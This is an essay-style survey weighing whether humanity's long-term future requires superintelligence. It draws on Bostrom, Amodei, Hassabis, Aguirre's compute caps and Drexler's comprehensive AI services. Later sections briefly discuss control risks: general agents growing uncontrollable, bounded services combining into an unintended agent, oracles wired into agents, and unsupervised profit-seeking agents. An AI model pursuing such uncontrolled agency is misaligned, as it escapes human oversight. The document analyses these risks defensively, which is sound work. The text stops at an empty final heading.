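# Whether humanity needs superintelligence to realize its long-term potential

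## What the question asks

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether humanity needs one to realize its long-term potential, meaning the most valuable futures that intelligent life from Earth could feasibly bring about. Some hold that a future without superintelligence would lose most of that value. Others think humans could achieve most of it with biological enhancement and more limited AI. Still others would build superintelligence, but only after a long wait.

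Suppose that millions of years from now, humans have settled the whole galaxy. They have beaten aging and live for thousands of years. Some of their machines do a particular job better than any human could, but they have never built a superintelligence and never will. Whether this humanity has succeeded or has thrown away nearly everything it could have had depends on what several words mean, starting with "superintelligence."

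### Superintelligence and lesser kinds of AI

The usual meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect that far outdoes the ablest people at almost everything, from creative scientific work to wisdom and dealing with others. *AI as IA* (2025), a work on AI as an aid to human thinking, quotes the similar wording in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Under both definitions, the intellect need not be conscious, and it can be made of any material, so it need not be a computer program. Cultured brain tissue would qualify if it were intelligent enough, and so, presumably, would a human whose intelligence genetic engineering had raised far enough above everyone else's. If the settlers enhanced themselves that much, their galaxy would contain superintelligence.

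Human-level general AI does most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human, without greatly exceeding the best humans across the board. Narrow AI is AI for one field or task. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the two by adaptability: a narrow system performs its one function at human level or better but cannot carry its skill over to new goals and contexts. Software that predicts the shapes of proteins is a common example. Bostrom's book allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in one field and are useless outside it. The settlers can have any number of these.

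These boundaries are blurry. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, cites the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that generality is not a yes-or-no property and propose five levels of it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines overtake us. It argues that excelling at one type of task is not a reason to expect broad ability, and that a silly mistake does not disprove outstanding general ability. If that is right, a machine could outdo every human at mathematics and experimental design, fail at things a child can do, and fit none of the three categories. Doubts that humanity needs superintelligence are much easier to defend if the settlers may own machines like that.

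### Would a million human-level AIs count?

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarizes the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on problems that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. Each form suits different tasks, but Bostrom thinks any of them could eventually produce the others, so all three have the same reach in the long run.

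The collective form of superintelligence is a problem for anyone who wants to stop at human-level AI, because software is easy to copy. Whoever has one AI that works like a skilled human can, given enough computers, have a million. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the coordination of many such systems as a plausible path to superintelligence, by analogy with human organizations. Those organizations seem to get their strength from specialization and from parallel work, which gets around the limits of a single mind, and AI copies can have both. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances that work separately or together at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Each instance is already smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, so his example starts well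 above human level. The argument is less secure for copies that are merely competent.

*Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, counts a group as collectively intelligent only if its joint output beats what its best member would produce alone. The condition is g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x), where fᵢ(x) is what agent i produces by itself on problem x and g is what the group produces under the interaction structure I. A larger n does not guarantee this, since even a million agents cannot build on one another's work if they never read it.

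Even a group that passes this test may fall well short of Bostrom's collective form. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry that draws on his book, such a system must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Present-day humanity, with its universities and companies, is already a collective that outdoes any single person, so the system would have to vastly outstrip humanity as a whole. A million AIs that cooperated about as well as a million human scientists would enlarge the world's research workforce without vastly outstripping it, but a million that pooled their memories and ran at fifty times human speed might well do so. Bostrom's 1998 definition was stricter in that it excluded companies and the scientific community, on the grounds that they are not intellects and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them.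 Yet he allowed that an ensemble of networked computers could be an intellect, and a million cooperating AIs look like both a scientific community and a computer network.

If the settlers run billions of human-level AIs, a critic can fairly reply that they did build superintelligence, so their success is no evidence about whether humanity could succeed without it.

### Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe

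An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) gave the first version of this definition. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) classified existential catastrophes by how they relate to technological maturity, the point at which a civilization can produce wealth and control nature to a degree "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who no longer belong to our species still count.

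Nick Bostrom distinguishes four classes of existential risk. In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way, where "dismally" means that only a small part of the achievable value can come about. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently. The first two are matters of fact about survival and technology, while the last two require a judgment about value.

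Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. Civilization may collapse and never recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or plateau, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. Bostrom's example of a cause of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks new technology. His 2002 paper also listed "technological arrest", in which the next steps prove too hard. He doubts that a plateau would last, because the longer it continues, the more likely it is that civilization will move toward either maturity or collapse.

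### Four senses of "necessary"

People who agree on every fact about the settled galaxy can still disagree about whether superintelligence was necessary, because it could be necessary in at least four senses: by definition, causally, practically, or by value.

The definitional sense yields a quick proof. Bostrom lists abilities that a mature civilization would presumably have, such as colonizing space with self-replicating probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local materials) and re-engineering human biology. It could also run whole-brain emulations, which are computer models of particular brains detailed enough to think as the originals did, and build wholly artificial superintelligent minds. If humanity never becomes able to do these things, it never reaches maturity. It has then stagnated permanently, which is an existential catastrophe.

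However, the proof is about ability. Bostrom adds in a note that a mature civilization need not deploy all these technologies, so long as it could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it chose. Settlers who know how to build a superintelligence but decline to do so are therefore mature. Elsewhere in the paper, he writes that a mature civilization "would be superintelligent" or have superintelligent advisers. That remark is part of an argument about why such a civilization would be safe. It is best read as a prediction about what mature civilizations will do, because it would contradict the note if it were part of the definition.

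If the settlers could not build a superintelligence even if they tried, they might still reach maturity, because the definition only requires them to come "close to the maximum." It is based on productivity and control over nature, and mentions superintelligence only as an illustration. A civilization that has spent a million years refining its engineering might use matter and energy almost as well as physics permits without having learned to build a superintelligence. Bostrom gives no figure for how close is close enough. His categories also have a gap, since a civilization that levels off just short of maturity meets his general definition of permanent stagnation but fits none of the three subclasses.

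The label also does not measure the loss. Bostrom calls the loss of maturity a "prima facie" enormous one because mature capabilities could plausibly produce outcomes of great value. That is a claim about consequences, and it may be false in a particular case. He also says that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. Whether the settlers have lost much depends on the other three senses.

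Superintelligence is causally necessary for a given great future if no other route leads there. This is a very strong claim, because a single workable alternative would refute it. If humans with narrow tools could cure aging and send out working probes, however long it took, then superintelligence would not be causally necessary for the settlers' galaxy, though it might still be necessary for something better.

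Whether superintelligence is necessary in practice depends on how likely humanity is to realize its potential without it. Suppose the route without superintelligence takes T years and humanity faces a constant yearly risk h of existential catastrophe. The chance of surviving to the end is then (1 − h)^T. One possible value for h is the 0.1% yearly extinction risk that, as Bostrom reports, the Stern Review of climate economics used in its calculations for the British government. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and roughly one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years. A route that long could be possible in principle, yet almost no civilization would finish it. The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and the yearly risk need not stay constant. It would change if humanity attained what the philosopher Toby Ord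 calls existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low.

Superintelligence carries its own risk. If building it would cause a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise end all further danger, it offers the better odds only when 1 − p is greater than (1 − h)^T, the chance of surviving T years without it at a yearly risk of h. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and a thousand years without superintelligence, p has to be below about 63%.

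Superintelligence is necessary by value if the best futures consist partly of superintelligent minds. Perhaps such minds could have experiences or understanding more valuable than any in a human life. The settlers' galaxy would then lack something however safe and prosperous it became, and better technology in human hands would not supply it. Someone can hold this view while rejecting causal and practical necessity entirely. The view differs from the claim that the best futures contain enormous numbers of digital minds, because the settlers could fill their galaxy with emulations of ordinary human brains, which are digital but not superintelligent. Superintelligent machines would not guarantee a good future. Bostrom's example of a flawed realization is a world in which machine intelligence replaces biological life and nobody is conscious to enjoy the wealth.

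### Never, later, and how much is enough

Forgoing superintelligence means never building it, so an argument against forgoing it is not an argument against delaying it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) first compares launching immediately with never launching, and finds that launching is better even at a very high risk of disaster. When he then lets the launch date vary, he finds that if the initial risk is high, it is often better to wait some years for safety research.

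That paper counts only the interests of people now alive, most of whom would die during a century's delay. Over the whole future, the loss from waiting looks tiny. In 2013 Bostrom called a delay of several million years "brief", because a civilization that spreads at less than the speed of light needs billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. One can therefore hold that delaying superintelligence would lose almost none of humanity's long-term potential and that never building it would lose nearly all of it. It seems to Bostrom that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date, favor building superintelligence eventually.

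A delay in building superintelligence can become permanent without anyone choosing that, if the institutions that enforce a ban outlast the reasons for it. Settlers who keep the knowledge to build it and the freedom to change their minds have so far only delayed it.

The settled galaxy is surely a good future, with vast numbers of long and happy lives, but it may not contain most of the achievable value. Bostrom's standard for success is realizing "a reasonably large part" of humanity's potential. If the galaxy is worth 60 units and the best feasible future 100, the settlers have fallen short, but nobody would call the result a catastrophe. If the best feasible future is worth 10,000, the same galaxy holds 0.6% of what was possible. On Bostrom's terms that is a catastrophe, even if none of the inhabitants ever notice. The answer therefore depends on how much value superhuman or digital minds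 would add. It also depends on what is feasible. If nobody could ever build a superintelligence and keep its aims in line with anything of value, the futures that such minds would have filled were never available, and the settlers may have achieved nearly all the value they could.

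## The case that a great future needs superintelligence

People who think humanity needs superintelligence usually doubt that a galaxy like the settlers' could ever come about without one. Their argument goes like this:

1. Most of the value that humanity could achieve lies in a technologically mature future.
2. Maturity takes discoveries and coordination that are beyond humans who have no superintelligence.
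3. A civilization that stays below maturity eventually perishes.
4. Therefore, forgoing superintelligence costs about as much as extinction.

If most of the value lies in maturity and humans cannot reach it by themselves, then forgoing superintelligence already loses most of the value. The further claim that immature civilizations perish answers two objections, both of which assume that humanity survives for a very long time. The first is that humans who seem unable to reach maturity today might manage it in a hundred thousand years. The second is that a humanity that never matured might last so long that its ordinary lives added up to a great deal of value.

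The argument keeps much of its force if maturity without superintelligence is unlikely rather than impossible. Let q be the chance that humanity reaches a great future without superintelligence, and suppose that this future would be as good as the one superintelligence could bring. If such a future is worth V, extinction loses V, and forgoing superintelligence loses (1 − q)V on average. At q = 10%, the expected loss from forgoing superintelligence is 90% of the loss from extinction. At q = 50%, it is half, and the comparison with extinction starts to seem strained.

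Humanity has to survive the T years the work takes, and the work has to be within human ability, which has probability c. So q = c(1 − h)^T, where h is again the yearly risk. If c is 50%, the work takes a thousand years, and the yearly risk is the Stern Review's 0.1%, then q is about 18%. Someone can therefore think that humans may well be clever enough and still believe that forgoing superintelligence would lose most of what extinction would lose.

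### Stagnation compared with extinction

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a 2025 essay on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, puts numbers on the conclusion. It is addressed to longtermists, who give great moral weight to the people of the far future, and it compares two disasters. In the first, AI with the wrong aims kills everyone this century, and the future is worth nothing. In the second, people fear AI too much to develop it, and humanity lives on Earth for another 100,000 years, about as well off as today, until a supervolcano or an asteroid ends it. The writer guesses that this second future realizes a billionth (10⁻⁹) of what was possible. That is far more than nothing in absolute terms, but the two disasters look almost the same next to a future that realizes 50% of humanity's potential.

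If Earth holds ten billion people at a time and each lives a hundred years, 100,000 years contain about 10¹³ lives. If that is a billionth of humanity's full potential, the whole is about 10²² lives, as many as a hundred thousand Earths could support over a billion years. The settlers' galaxy could support that many without superintelligence, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the assumption that nobody could settle space without advanced AI.

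Taken at face value, the numbers would also justify a startling gamble. Suppose that building advanced AI either kills everyone or brings a future worth 50% of humanity's potential. Building it is then better than stagnation at any risk of extinction below 99.9999998%. The writer does not draw that conclusion, and finds the case for existential risk from AI compelling. The threshold is so high because the choice is between building AI now and never building it. Anyone who could wait until the risk fell would have no reason to accept such odds.

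The comparison also counts only total value. Extinction this century would kill everyone now alive, and stagnation would not, so anyone who gives extra weight to living people will think extinction much worse. That does not settle the case for forgoing superintelligence. In a 2026 paper that counts only living people, Bostrom likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

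The essay's definition of "advanced AI" also requires less than superintelligence. It covers, at a minimum, systems that can plan, act on their plans and understand their strategic situation, and an AI that did this about as well as a competent human professional would qualify. The writer expects space settlement to need AI because managing self-replicating probes and distant societies would almost certainly take "autonomous, intelligent agents". That is plausible, because a probe ten light-years away would need twenty years to get an answer from Earth. But a machine can be autonomous without being superintelligent.

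### Whether an immature civilization would perish

Most of the essay's disasters are natural, and natural disasters may leave humanity plenty of time. If a disaster on the scale of the essay's supervolcano or asteroid happens once in 100,000 years on average, the yearly risk is about 0.001%. Humanity would then have a 99% chance of surviving a thousand years and a 90% chance of surviving ten thousand. It would be surprising if science achieved little in that time. The premise that immature civilizations perish holds only if the world is more dangerous than this, and the likeliest source of extra danger is human technology.

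In a 2023 interview with Florence Read of UnHerd, Nick Bostrom said that it would be "tragic" never to develop advanced AI, and that he thinks "all the paths to really great futures" eventually go through machine superintelligence. He did not explicitly call the failure to build it an existential catastrophe, but he had said earlier in the interview that humanity could suffer one by getting permanently locked into a "radically suboptimal state". If every great future does require superintelligence, a permanent ban on building it seems to fit that description.

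Bostrom described to Read what might go wrong while humanity went without superintelligence, but gave no argument that humans could not reach a great future without it. He feared that AI could become so stigmatized that governments banned it more or less forever, and that humanity would then go extinct some other way, perhaps through synthetic biology. He also thought civilization was unlikely to "remain on track for a thousand years" while it waited. He still considered a permanent ban improbable, and he wanted people to worry about AI somewhat more than they did at the time.

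Bostrom also argued that the order of inventions matters. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of killing everyone. If they arrive in that order, humanity must survive all three, a chance of 0.9³, or about 73%. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, he expects it to handle the other two dangers, so the chance is 90%. He admitted that the real choice is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI.

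This is a good argument for building superintelligence early if someone is going to build it anyway, but a weaker argument against never building it. A humanity that never builds superintelligence faces only the dangers from biotechnology and nanotechnology, and it survives both 81% of the time. If the risk from AI is raised to 20%, never building superintelligence becomes slightly safer than building it first. This comparison holds only if humanity has to survive those dangers just once. If they recur every year, humanity's chance of surviving without superintelligence keeps falling.

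### What more intelligence buys

How much a superhuman mind could achieve that people could not is a separate question from how long people would survive. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence the way economists think about labor. They ask how much an additional worker adds to output when everything else stays the same. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei would similarly ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

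He lists several things that can hold a very intelligent system back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few accelerator results to choose between the many theories. Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are. Laws, habits and governments get in the way, and some limits, such as the speed of light, are absolute.

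He thinks more intelligence would help biology a great deal. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large workforce could pursue them all at once.

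Amodei concludes that powerful AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, but very skeptical of a hundred years of progress in a single year, because some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

By his own account these are guesses, and they are about how much AI would speed up progress, measured against what human biologists would achieve anyway. He expects science would learn to cure or prevent most mental illness within about a hundred years "even if AI was not involved". He also thinks human science is on track to eliminate most cancer this century, because death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would be about 78% lower after 75 years. Near the end he writes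 that AI offers a chance "to get us there more quickly".

The evidence could not have shown more than that. Humans made every discovery on Amodei's list, so the list cannot show whether there are discoveries humans could never make. He also says little about the technologies that matter most to the argument from necessity, such as space exploration and mind uploading, because he wants to avoid a science-fiction tone. He expects uploading to take longer than the five to ten years he considers, even with powerful AI.

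Other laboratory leaders have also mostly made claims about speed and abundance. Demis Hassabis came closest to a claim of necessity when he told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he would be very worried about society today if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming. "I think we need the cavalry today," he said. He does not expect countries to act together quickly enough on climate change, so he sees no solution except more technology, some of it AI-assisted. But these are problems of the next fifty years, and he has in mind an AI with all the cognitive abilities that humans have. His test is whether it could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew.

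Hassabis's other statements are more sweeping, but they come no closer to claiming that superintelligence is necessary. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quotes his best case, a "radical abundance" in which we have solved the biggest problems of society. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, reports that he expects us to "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy" in 2030. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so nobody should take the date literally. In 2026, he told an audience at Stanford that DeepMind's original plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). He described the second step as building tools so that the best scientists could make "much faster progress".

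PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims saying AGI could be here* quotes a similar promise from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will let everyone on earth accomplish more than the most impactful person can now. The article also notes that these executives have an obvious interest in the technology's success. They have every reason to call it indispensable, so it is significant that they mostly promise faster progress.

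### From "very hard" to "impossible"

The EA Forum essay does argue that advanced AI would do more than speed up progress. The writer says that a future without it is one of "perpetual technological stagnation", because the scientific and coordination problems on the way to maturity far exceed "our current abilities". But we can infer little from present abilities about what people could do with a thousand more years of accumulated knowledge and better instruments. Later the writer makes the weaker claim that without AI the probability of a great future is "significantly reduced", so much that such a future is practically infeasible. A fall from 90% to 45% would be a significant reduction, yet it would still leave humanity with a decent chance.

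Hassabis's own work shows how badly this kind of inference can go wrong. He told the Stanford audience that about fifty years of laboratory work had given biologists the structures of some 150,000 proteins, out of about 200 million. At that rate, the rest would have taken more than 60,000 years, and an observer could easily have concluded that humans would never finish. DeepMind then built AlphaFold, a narrow AI that predicts a structure in seconds, and put its predictions for all 200 million in a public database. These are predictions rather than measurements, and AlphaFold could not have learned to make them without the 150,000 structures people had already worked out. Still, humans designed AlphaFold themselves, and it was not superintelligent.

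A defender of necessity instead needs evidence that some problem on the way to maturity is beyond any number of human minds, however long they work and whatever tools they build. Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence illustrates this. No number of chimpanzees could design a bridge, and perhaps humans are equally unable to design self-replicating probes or cure aging. But humans, unlike chimpanzees, can write down what they learn, divide a problem among specialists and build instruments that make up for their weaknesses, so it is at least unclear whether our limits are of the same kind.

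The game of Go offers some support for the view that a great future needs superintelligence. People have played it for more than two thousand years, and professionals for hundreds, yet in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo found strategies that, according to Hassabis, nobody had discovered. People can evidently miss good ideas despite centuries of effort. If reaching maturity depends on such ideas, giving people more time may not be enough. But AlphaGo is a narrow system, so the example supports only a need for machines that search better than we do in a particular field.

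Nobody can rule out such a barrier. The defender may do better to argue that q is small than to argue for impossibility. Some evidence supports a small q, since research productivity (the rate of technological progress divided by the research effort that produces it) has been declining. If the decline continues, T could become very long, which is nearly as bad as impossibility when the yearly risk is high.

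### Delays that intelligence cannot remove

If experiments, materials and politics set the pace of progress, a superintelligence would have to wait just as people do. Amodei takes this objection seriously. If waiting takes up a share s of the time a project needs, intelligence can speed the project up by at most a factor of 1/s. The limit is tenfold when a tenth of the time is waiting, and twofold when half of it is. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Amodei thinks they should arguably have done so in about two, so even his faster timeline includes some waiting.

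He replies that these obstacles limit what intelligence can do at first, but that it gets around them over time. A clever enough system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator to produce the missing data. It might also design drugs so effective that small trials are enough, since trials are often large and slow only because the drugs barely work. The laws of physics would still be a limit, but most other delays would shrink.

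This reply is good evidence that superintelligence would speed things up a lot. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence is necessary, because human scientists also find ways around obstacles, only more slowly. When progress depends on waiting, people wait about as long as a superintelligence would, so they lose little by thinking slowly. The settlers' disadvantage therefore shrinks as the objection gets stronger.

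How much the handicap matters depends on the yearly risk of catastrophe. Suppose that superintelligence turns a thousand years of work into a hundred. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of surviving until the work is done rises from 37% to 90%, so the speed matters a lot. If it is 0.001%, the chance rises only from 99% to 99.9%, and even a 1% risk of catastrophe from building superintelligence would outweigh the gain.

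Political obstacles are harder to overcome with technology. Amodei himself sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy and peace as it favors health, because conflict has more than one side and every side can use AI. He is also less confident that AI can fix poverty and inequality than that it can invent new technologies. Hassabis hopes technology will make some agreements unnecessary. If AI helps people perfect fusion, batteries or superconductors, clean energy could become so cheap that nobody would need persuading to use it. But when Perrigo asked who would own the new wealth, Hassabis said the world would probably need a new political philosophy.

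So far, the case that superintelligence would solve humanity's coordination problems is mainly that it would make some of them disappear. Cheap energy, for example, might remove the need for a climate treaty. But cheap energy would not stop somebody from releasing an engineered plague, and dangers of that kind are the main reason to think that an immature civilization would perish.

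## The case that humans with narrower AI are enough

Many people who oppose building superintelligence accept that it could do things nothing else could. They think humans with good narrow AI tools could still have an excellent future, and that these tools are much less likely than superintelligence to kill everyone.

### Many specialized systems in place of one general one

Their simplest argument is that a general agent able to plan and improve itself becomes harder to control as it grows more capable, and past some level nobody could stop it. If researchers never learn to give such an agent good aims, its value to humanity rises with its capability up to that level and then plunges, which limits how useful a general agent can be.

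Together, specialized AI systems might achieve far more than any general agent that people could still control. AlphaFold, for example, has no model of the world that includes itself, so it cannot make plans to protect itself or gain power. People could build thousands of systems like it, each superhuman at its own job. With them, people might develop new technologies, cure most diseases and perhaps settle space.

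A superintelligence with good aims would do better than narrow systems, since it could do whatever they do and probably a great deal more. Anyone who argues that narrower AI is enough has to concede this. How much the concession matters depends on how much of humanity's potential narrow systems could realize. If they could realize only a tiny part, the argument shows only that a small success is better than extinction.

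Narrow systems also answer only the questions that people put to them. A critic can object that without general AI, nobody would know which questions to ask or which systems to build. Amodei's example of CRISPR partly supports this objection. Biologists spent much of the long wait for gene editing finding out how CRISPR worked, so they were not simply overlooking the idea, but a program that predicted protein structures would not have suggested it to them. One reply is that human-level AI would be no better at choosing questions, since by definition it thinks about as well as we do. This reply works against the case for human-level AI but not the case for superintelligence, which might have thought of gene editing much sooner.

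Still, the biologists did think of it eventually. The objection is a good reason to expect slower progress without superintelligence, but it doesn't support the claim that superintelligence is necessary unless some important questions would never occur to any human.

### Keeping autonomy, generality and intelligence apart

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in March 2025), Anthony Aguirre would allow much more than narrow AI. Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, also works with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. He distinguishes autonomy (acting independently), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three. A machine that did the same at or above the level of top experts could replace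 people wholesale.

Aguirre calls such a machine "full AGI." This is a higher bar than human-level general AI, because no single human is an expert at everything. He wants governments to prevent full AGI and superintelligence but let companies build what he calls Tool AI, which people can control because it is weak in at least one of the three properties or comes with strong guarantees.

A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A simple personal assistant may be general and autonomous without being very intelligent, and an "oracle" that answers hard questions on any subject but never acts is general and intelligent but not autonomous. A developer with a fixed computing budget could also build a hybrid by spending half of it on broad training and half on training in a single field, which could produce a system that is superhuman in that field and nearly human-level elsewhere.

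Under Aguirre's plan, developers would report how much computation they use, and governments would cap it. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they were not at fault, unless they could show the systems were safe. Regulators would license the most capable systems. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the necessary chips.

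The caps would still allow a great deal of useful AI. They would start at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total for each model and 10²⁰ per second while it runs. The first figure is about fifty times his estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. AlphaFold used roughly a 100,000th as much computation as GPT-4, or about one five-millionth of the cap on total operations.

But a fixed cap would weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI followed the same trend, after five years 10²⁷ operations would do what had taken about 10²⁹. He accepts that governments might have to lower the caps, or replace them with rules based on what systems can do. A civilization that intended to rely on AI tools for thousands of years would have to keep rewriting those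 rules.

The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre admits that developers who push hard on one tend to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. An oracle that can recommend what to do next is close to being an agent, because a short program could pass its answers to other software, return the results and prompt it for the next step. Aguirre suggests training systems with a limited ability to plan, or oracles that avoid questions about action. Either restriction would make the systems less useful, since people who want to cure a disease mostly want to know what to do.

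Aguirre claims that Tool AI can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that physics does not need an AI physicist because human physicists already exist and would make good use of better tools. He says the same of medicine. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models no larger than GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". Aguirre accepts that immortality and cures for every disease would take longer, and considers this a real drawback.

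Like Amodei's, these claims are about decades, and humanity could have a few good decades and go on to realize either 5% or 95% of its long-term potential. Aguirre can leave that question open because he does not insist on forgoing superintelligence forever. If superintelligence turns out to offer some great benefit that tools cannot, he would have humanity wait until someone can build it safely.

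### General ability from many services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks AI can become as general as anyone could want without a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he calls this prospect "comprehensive AI services." A service performs a task, usually one with a clear end. A translation system, for instance, might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but it would only translate a text and then stop.

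Drexler observes that no single service needs every ability, so no single system has to have them all. People need a general way to add new abilities, and that can be a service too. Some systems would interpret a request, others would design something to meet it, and others would test the result and improve it as users reported problems. AI could also gradually take over AI research, since that research consists of tasks that humans do. Progress would then accelerate across a collection of tools, with no need for an agent that rewrites itself. In the EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), his name for these services, would get from their range the generality expected of AGI.

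This arrangement partly answers the worry about who asks the questions, since services could propose designs that nobody had thought of while people still decided what they wanted. It also helps with safety, because engineers could test each part separately and have independent systems check one another's work. Drexler adds that developers who optimize a system for a bounded task remove whatever the task does not require, which leaves the system no spare capacity for planning to take over the world.

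But the settlers could not adopt the whole scheme and still say they had done without superintelligence. Drexler expects the services to reach a superintelligent level together, and in the talk he presented them as the short path to superintelligence. Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence can be a network of computers, so a full set of services would probably qualify. Drexler claims that humanity does not need a superintelligent *agent*, and someone can accept that while believing that every great future needs superintelligence. People who want to stop at tools can borrow his design, but they would have to stop adding services at some point, and he gives them no reason to choose one point over another.

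AI development since 2019 has only partly matched Drexler's model. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his abstract picture fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had argued that a general system would work better as a combination of distinct components than as one undifferentiated network that learned every task. Yet a single language model can converse, translate and write programs, so putting many abilities in one system seems to have been easier than his argument suggested.

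Another danger is that bounded services might combine into an agent that nobody intended. If one service makes plans, another writes software and a third persuades customers, and each can call on the others, together they might pursue some aim for months, although none was designed to do so. Drexler concedes that there is no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together might develop such risky behavior. But he argues that preventing it should be easier than confining a superintelligent agent that can modify itself.

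That is plausible, but a civilization that relies on tools for thousands of years must do so successfully the whole time. Aguirre, drawing on Drexler's model, proposes that people should be able to follow what a system's components pass to one another and that no component should come close to AGI on its own. The combined system would still be highly general and highly capable. Only human control over its actions would separate it from the systems he wants to forbid.

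Somebody might also build an agent on purpose. Drexler sees little practical reason to, because services could do all the useful work. This may be true for an economy as a whole, but a person who wants to get rich might pay a lot for an unsupervised agent that makes money any way it can. Drexler lists "money-maximizers" among the hardest problems, and he expects someone to build AGI eventually unless others prevent it.

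### Whether superintelligence would be much use

The case for narrower AI would be stronger if superintelligence had less to offer than people think. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, questions whether anyone has shown what it would achieve. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different abilities, and each species has roughly the ones its way of life requires. Extra intelligence can be a burden, because it may use more energy or bring in more information to sort through. Calling a machine more intelligent therefore means little without specifying which abilities it has and what they are for.

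The writer then presents a dilemma. A maximally intelligent machine might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much time and computing power that its answers would come too late. A machine that is better than humans at only some relevant things is more likely, but it might lack the ability a problem requires. Many of the worst problems also require a great many self-interested parties to coordinate changes in their behavior. A solution would have to work, be affordable and be morally acceptable to everyone, and perhaps no such solution exists.

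This is a good argument against worsening climate change now in the hope that superintelligence will fix it later, but it has less force over the long run. An answer that took three hundred years would come too late for today's climate but could still help a civilization that hoped to last a million. The doubts about building superintelligence also rest largely on the weaknesses of AI systems up to 2024, and such evidence quickly goes out of date. The writer doesn't argue that narrow AI would be enough, and if a coordination problem has no acceptable solution, neither superintelligence nor humans with narrow AI can solve it.

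The chapter even contains an argument against Aguirre. It endorses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy, because a machine that solves problems beyond human ability must be free to set goals, gather information and make plans. If so, there is a limit to how intelligent a passive tool can be. AlphaFold is some evidence against this, since it outperformed people without choosing any goals, but people had already stated its problem precisely. Dennett's claim is more plausible for problems that nobody has yet formulated, where narrow systems already looked weakest.

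### The dangers of narrow AI

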